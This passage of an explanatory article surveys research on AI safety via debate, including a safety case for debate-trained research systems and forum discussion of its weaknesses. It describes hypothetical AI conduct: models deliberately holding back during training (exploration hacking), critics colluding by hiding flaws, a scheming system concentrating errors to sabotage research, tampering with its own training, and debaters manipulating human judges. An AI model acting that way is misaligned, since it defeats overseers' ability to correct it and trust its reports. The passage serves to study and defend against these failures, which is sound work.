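To measure such mistakes, Salimi and colleagues collected 177 proposals that seven experts had labelled. When a single model acted as judge, 85% of the proposals it rewarded deserved the reward, compared with 100% for the panel. The researchers used the same 177 proposals to compare many versions of the judge, so the perfect score may partly come from choosing the version that best fit those proposals.

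The experiment only partly tests debate on open-ended work, because the discussion took place among the judges, no critic trained against the proposer, and the published abstract served as a hidden answer key. The reward also teaches the model to rediscover what a conference accepted, and would give no credit for a better idea that nobody had published.

Research is also hard to judge step by step because a paper can leave out the steps that would reveal a fault. Li and colleagues describe how an AI agent doing social science could calculate hundreds of statistics for different groups, then report only the most surprising one. If it made 200 comparisons with the usual 5% threshold for significance, about ten would look significant by chance. The calculation in the paper might be flawless, so a critic could expose the fault only by seeing the agent's working records of the other 199 comparisons.

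### The 2025 safety case

Buhl and colleagues sketched a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. They tried to set out everything a developer would have to show before relying on a debate-trained system to do research.

The setting is an AI company that uses a slightly superhuman system for its own AI research. One copy works in a datacentre with no outside connection. It spends perhaps 12 hours on a question that would take people one or two weeks, then returns a document like a research paper. Staff then reset the datacentre. A second copy answers researchers' questions but can't run code. The argument that the first copy is safe has four main claims.

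#### Claim 1: Training has come close to equilibrium

The developer first has to show that the debaters have learned to play the game about as well as possible. This requires a proof that good strategies exist for debaters with realistic computing power, signs that further training brings little improvement, and a reason to think that training has reached the best equilibrium rather than stopped somewhere worse.

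The last part is the hardest. Buhl and colleagues offer only weak evidence that ordinary training could find the equilibrium in a reasonable time, and they suspect that debaters may be slow to learn to turn intuitive knowledge into explicit arguments. Theory adds little so far. According to *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026), very few earlier papers analyse learning in debate. In those it discusses, two debaters repeat a game with fixed payoffs, and their average play is known to approach an equilibrium. The paper's own model is somewhat closer to real training because each round brings a new question and reveals a single verdict, and the learner doesn't know the judge's rule in advance.

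Training can reinforce a behavior only if the model tries it. Suppose a critic can make a decisive objection to a certain kind of false answer but does so only once in a million critiques. If training includes 50,000 chances to raise the objection, there is a 95% probability that the critic never raises it. The rewards would level off, and training would appear to the developer to have reached an equilibrium.

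The safety case therefore needs what Buhl and colleagues call exploration guarantees, which are evidence that the model isn't passing up much higher rewards by leaving good strategies untried. They admit that nobody knows how to get such guarantees, but they suggest several places to start:

- Keep the proposer fixed and train the critic further. If the proposer's reward barely falls, its strategy was probably close to the best available.
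- Sample many answers from a trusted model and keep the best, to estimate how much reward the model in training should have been able to find.
- Train another model to predict how much reward further exploration would bring.
- Look inside the network for signs that particular new training data would change its rewards sharply.

The first test would miss a proposer that was holding back if the critic was holding back too. *Exploration Hacking* (2026) found that leading models did not hold back spontaneously, but could plan to do so and carry out the plan when they had enough information about their training.

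One commenter on the forum thought that exploration guarantees would be nearly as hard to get as alignment itself. Suppose an AI has learned a password that people could easily check. A random 12-character password made of letters and digits has more than 10²¹ possibilities, so training would never find it by chance. The developer would need a model that would reveal whatever it had learned, which is much of what alignment means. The commenter added that debaters would probably always improve a little with more training, so developers wouldn't know when they had trained them enough.

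Buhl and colleagues don't claim to solve the hardest cases. They think the problem is at least easier to define than scheming, because it can be measured as the reward a model could have earned but didn't. Evidence that models aren't passing up reward would also be evidence against collusion, because a critic that keeps quiet about a flaw passes up a reward.

#### Claim 2: Errors are rare at equilibrium

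The developer next has to show that playing the debate well leads to true answers. Nobody can check the answers directly, so Buhl and colleagues compare the debate with an imaginary process that explores every argument and reply, and asks a human judge about each final claim. If each claim had ten parts and the debate lasted six rounds, the judge would have to assess a million final claims. The real debate follows only one path and is supposed to reach the same verdict.

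This comparison can fail in two ways. The debate might not reproduce the larger process, because of obfuscated arguments or a lack of stability. Or the larger process might be wrong, because the people in it judge some claims badly. The second kind of failure includes errors by a model that imitates human judges, which is needed because no company could have people judge every training debate.

Researchers could use trial debates in mathematics to measure how often human judges are right, but the results might not apply to other subjects. In those, researchers could at least look for known biases. Buhl and colleagues expect good human input to be among the hardest parts of the case to establish, and they don't know how low the rate of systematic error would have to be.

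#### Claim 3: Continued training stops the system from drifting

A system that was honest in training could behave differently when it is given new tasks or detects that training is over. Buhl and colleagues would therefore never stop training it. Developers would keep using debates to assess its answers and actions, and would regularly update it with the same reward rule.

This works only if little can go wrong between updates. Christiano calls a setting low-stakes if *ρk* is small compared with everything at stake, where *ρ* is the greatest loss one decision can cause and *k* is the number of decisions before the next update. If a bad decision costs at most £100 and updates come every 50 decisions, at most £5,000 is at risk before the next update.

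If the training objective were perfect, the system's total shortfall over *T* decisions, compared with an aligned system, would grow no faster than *ρk*√*T*. With 100 times as many decisions, the limit on the total shortfall would be only ten times as high, so the average shortfall per decision would shrink towards zero. But real objectives have errors, and continued training can't remove a fault that the judge keeps rewarding.

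#### Claim 4: A few errors can't do much harm

The last claim concerns the setting, which determines what error rate is tolerable. Suppose a system answers 10,000 questions with an error rate of 0.1%, or about ten errors. That is tolerable if each error wastes a researcher's afternoon, but not if any one of them could cause a catastrophe. If errors are independent, the chance of answering all 10,000 questions without an error is about 1 in 22,000. To keep the chance of any error to 1%, the error rate would have to be about one in a million.

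Buhl and colleagues argue that sabotaging research inside the datacentre would take many bad actions, so ten wouldn't be enough. As an extra precaution, the finished paper would go through several debates, and staff would use it only if it passed them all.

The average number of errors can't settle this claim. Suppose runs of 10,000 actions average ten errors, and sabotage takes 20. If errors occur at random, only about 0.3% of runs will contain that many. But a system could deliberately make 20 errors in half of its runs and none in the rest, with the same average. Buhl and colleagues assume the worst about each error, as if the system were a highly competent schemer. They also say that the calculation should allow for uncertainty about the error rate, and that the runs must not be able to coordinate. A developer would therefore need to show that the number of errors in any one run is limited,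 which is harder than showing that the average is low.

One of the paper's authors agreed with a commenter that this claim is the weakest of the four. A persuasive system might talk staff out of the precautions, or an agent might tamper with its own continued training.

The third claim also fails in high-stakes settings, because no update can undo a catastrophe. Buhl and colleagues suggest two ideas for these settings, though they are far from confident that either will work. A system could put possible actions through something like a debate before taking any, and the methods developed to guarantee exploration might also reveal situations in which the system would behave badly.

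### Questions far from those people judge well

In the forum discussion, Wei Dai also questioned the assumption about human input, worrying that debaters would lead judges to questions unlike any they had thought about before. Judges might give confused answers, or need years of philosophical reflection to answer well. A debater might even find an argument that gets past a person's normal judgment, much as a "jailbreak" works on a chatbot.

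The first reply was that developers could keep the questions asked after deployment similar to those in training, and continue training the models that imitate human judges. Dai answered that the problem could arise earlier, while the debaters were still learning what persuaded judges.

Irving broadly agreed that this was a concern. He proposed looking for protocols that report uncertainty when a debate moves too far from questions that people usually get right. He also suggested stating parts of a subject as formal rules, so that fewer steps would depend on human judgment. People could check the rules using familiar examples and then rely on them in less familiar cases.

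Dai doubted this would work for philosophy, where promising formal theories have often turned out to be flawed. Irving replied with an analogy to physics. Newton's laws are wrong near the speed of light, but engineers can use them safely because they know the speeds at which people have tested them. Even if people could never follow the AI's better theory, they might be able to follow an argument that a question lies outside the range where their own theory works. The system would then decline to answer.

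This caution would limit what people can get from the AI, since it would know things they couldn't use. Irving thinks there is a chance the world could manage with that limit, but not if people needed perfect answers to survive competition between several AI systems. He said he was not at all confident in this view.

The physics analogy works because speed is easy to measure. A judge who doesn't understand relativity can still see that a spacecraft is moving at half the speed of light. Ethics and the philosophy of decision-making have no comparable measurement, and Dai argued that people often hold mistaken philosophical views confidently and are hard to talk out of them. Irving's approach therefore seems more promising in the sciences, where people have some record of when their methods fail.

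Another commenter doubted that two superhuman debaters would end up explaining subtle truths instead of competing to manipulate the judge. One author was also unsure, but thought manipulation would be harder to hide in a debate that follows a single line of argument.

### Why automated alignment research is a hard case

Three of the safety case's four authors also helped write *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, which appeared a year later and is more doubtful about using debate for the work the safety case describes. It examines a plan for AI systems to do the research needed to show that the next generation of AI is safe. That research would end in an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the next system isn't scheming. Bowkis and colleagues argue that the assessment could be badly wrong even if no AI is trying to sabotage it.

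Tasks can be crisp, such as proving a theorem, or fuzzy, meaning that experts may reasonably disagree about what counts as a good result. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to supervise, but others are hard because human judgment about them is systematically flawed. Alignment research includes many of these hard tasks. For example, researchers may train a small model to deceive people and then test ways of catching it, but someone has to judge how well the results apply to a much more capable system.

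Science usually corrects such misjudgments over time. Many nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through a substance called the aether, until experiments and a better theory changed their minds. But people may not get a second attempt at a safety assessment, because the first sign of a mistake could be harm done by the system they approved.

Bowkis and colleagues see two obstacles for debate and similar methods. First, breaking a fuzzy question into parts may leave parts that are fuzzy too. Breaking it up still helps if people judge the parts better than the whole, but nobody knows how often that is true in alignment research. Second, existing protocols lack a good way to combine uncertain pieces of evidence that may all be wrong for the same reason.

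Suppose that before seeing any research, a company thinks there is a 50% chance that its next system is scheming. It then receives ten reassuring papers, each twice as likely to appear if the system is honest as if it is scheming. If the papers are independent, the odds in favour of honesty rise to 2¹⁰, or 1,024 to 1, and the estimated chance of scheming falls to about 0.1%. If all ten depend on the same doubtful assumption, so that they are either all right or all wrong, they count as one paper. The odds are then 2 to 1, and the chance of scheming is still 33%. A judge who examined only one paper could not tell these two cases apart, as is true of correlated sources in general.

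Prover-estimator debate allows for such dependence, but it needs an agreed rule for how the answers to the parts determine the overall answer. Nobody has one for a large body of safety research. AI researchers could make the problem worse by producing far more papers than people can compare.

There is little direct evidence on using debate to review research, and it is not encouraging. *Detecting Research Sabotage with Debate & Slopvestigators* (Yudelson, Oza and colleagues, 2026) found that debate was little or no better than a lone judge at detecting sabotaged research code.

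Bowkis and colleagues suggest two ways to test oversight on fuzzy work while knowing the answers. Researchers could give non-experts questions that experts can settle, and measure how much debate helps them. Or they could use research projects that people completed after a model's training cutoff, for example by giving the model the project's records and measuring how well it continues the work. Training debaters on such tasks, with the answers hidden from the judge and not used to compute the reward, would test debate's intended use much more closely than another set of competition problems would.
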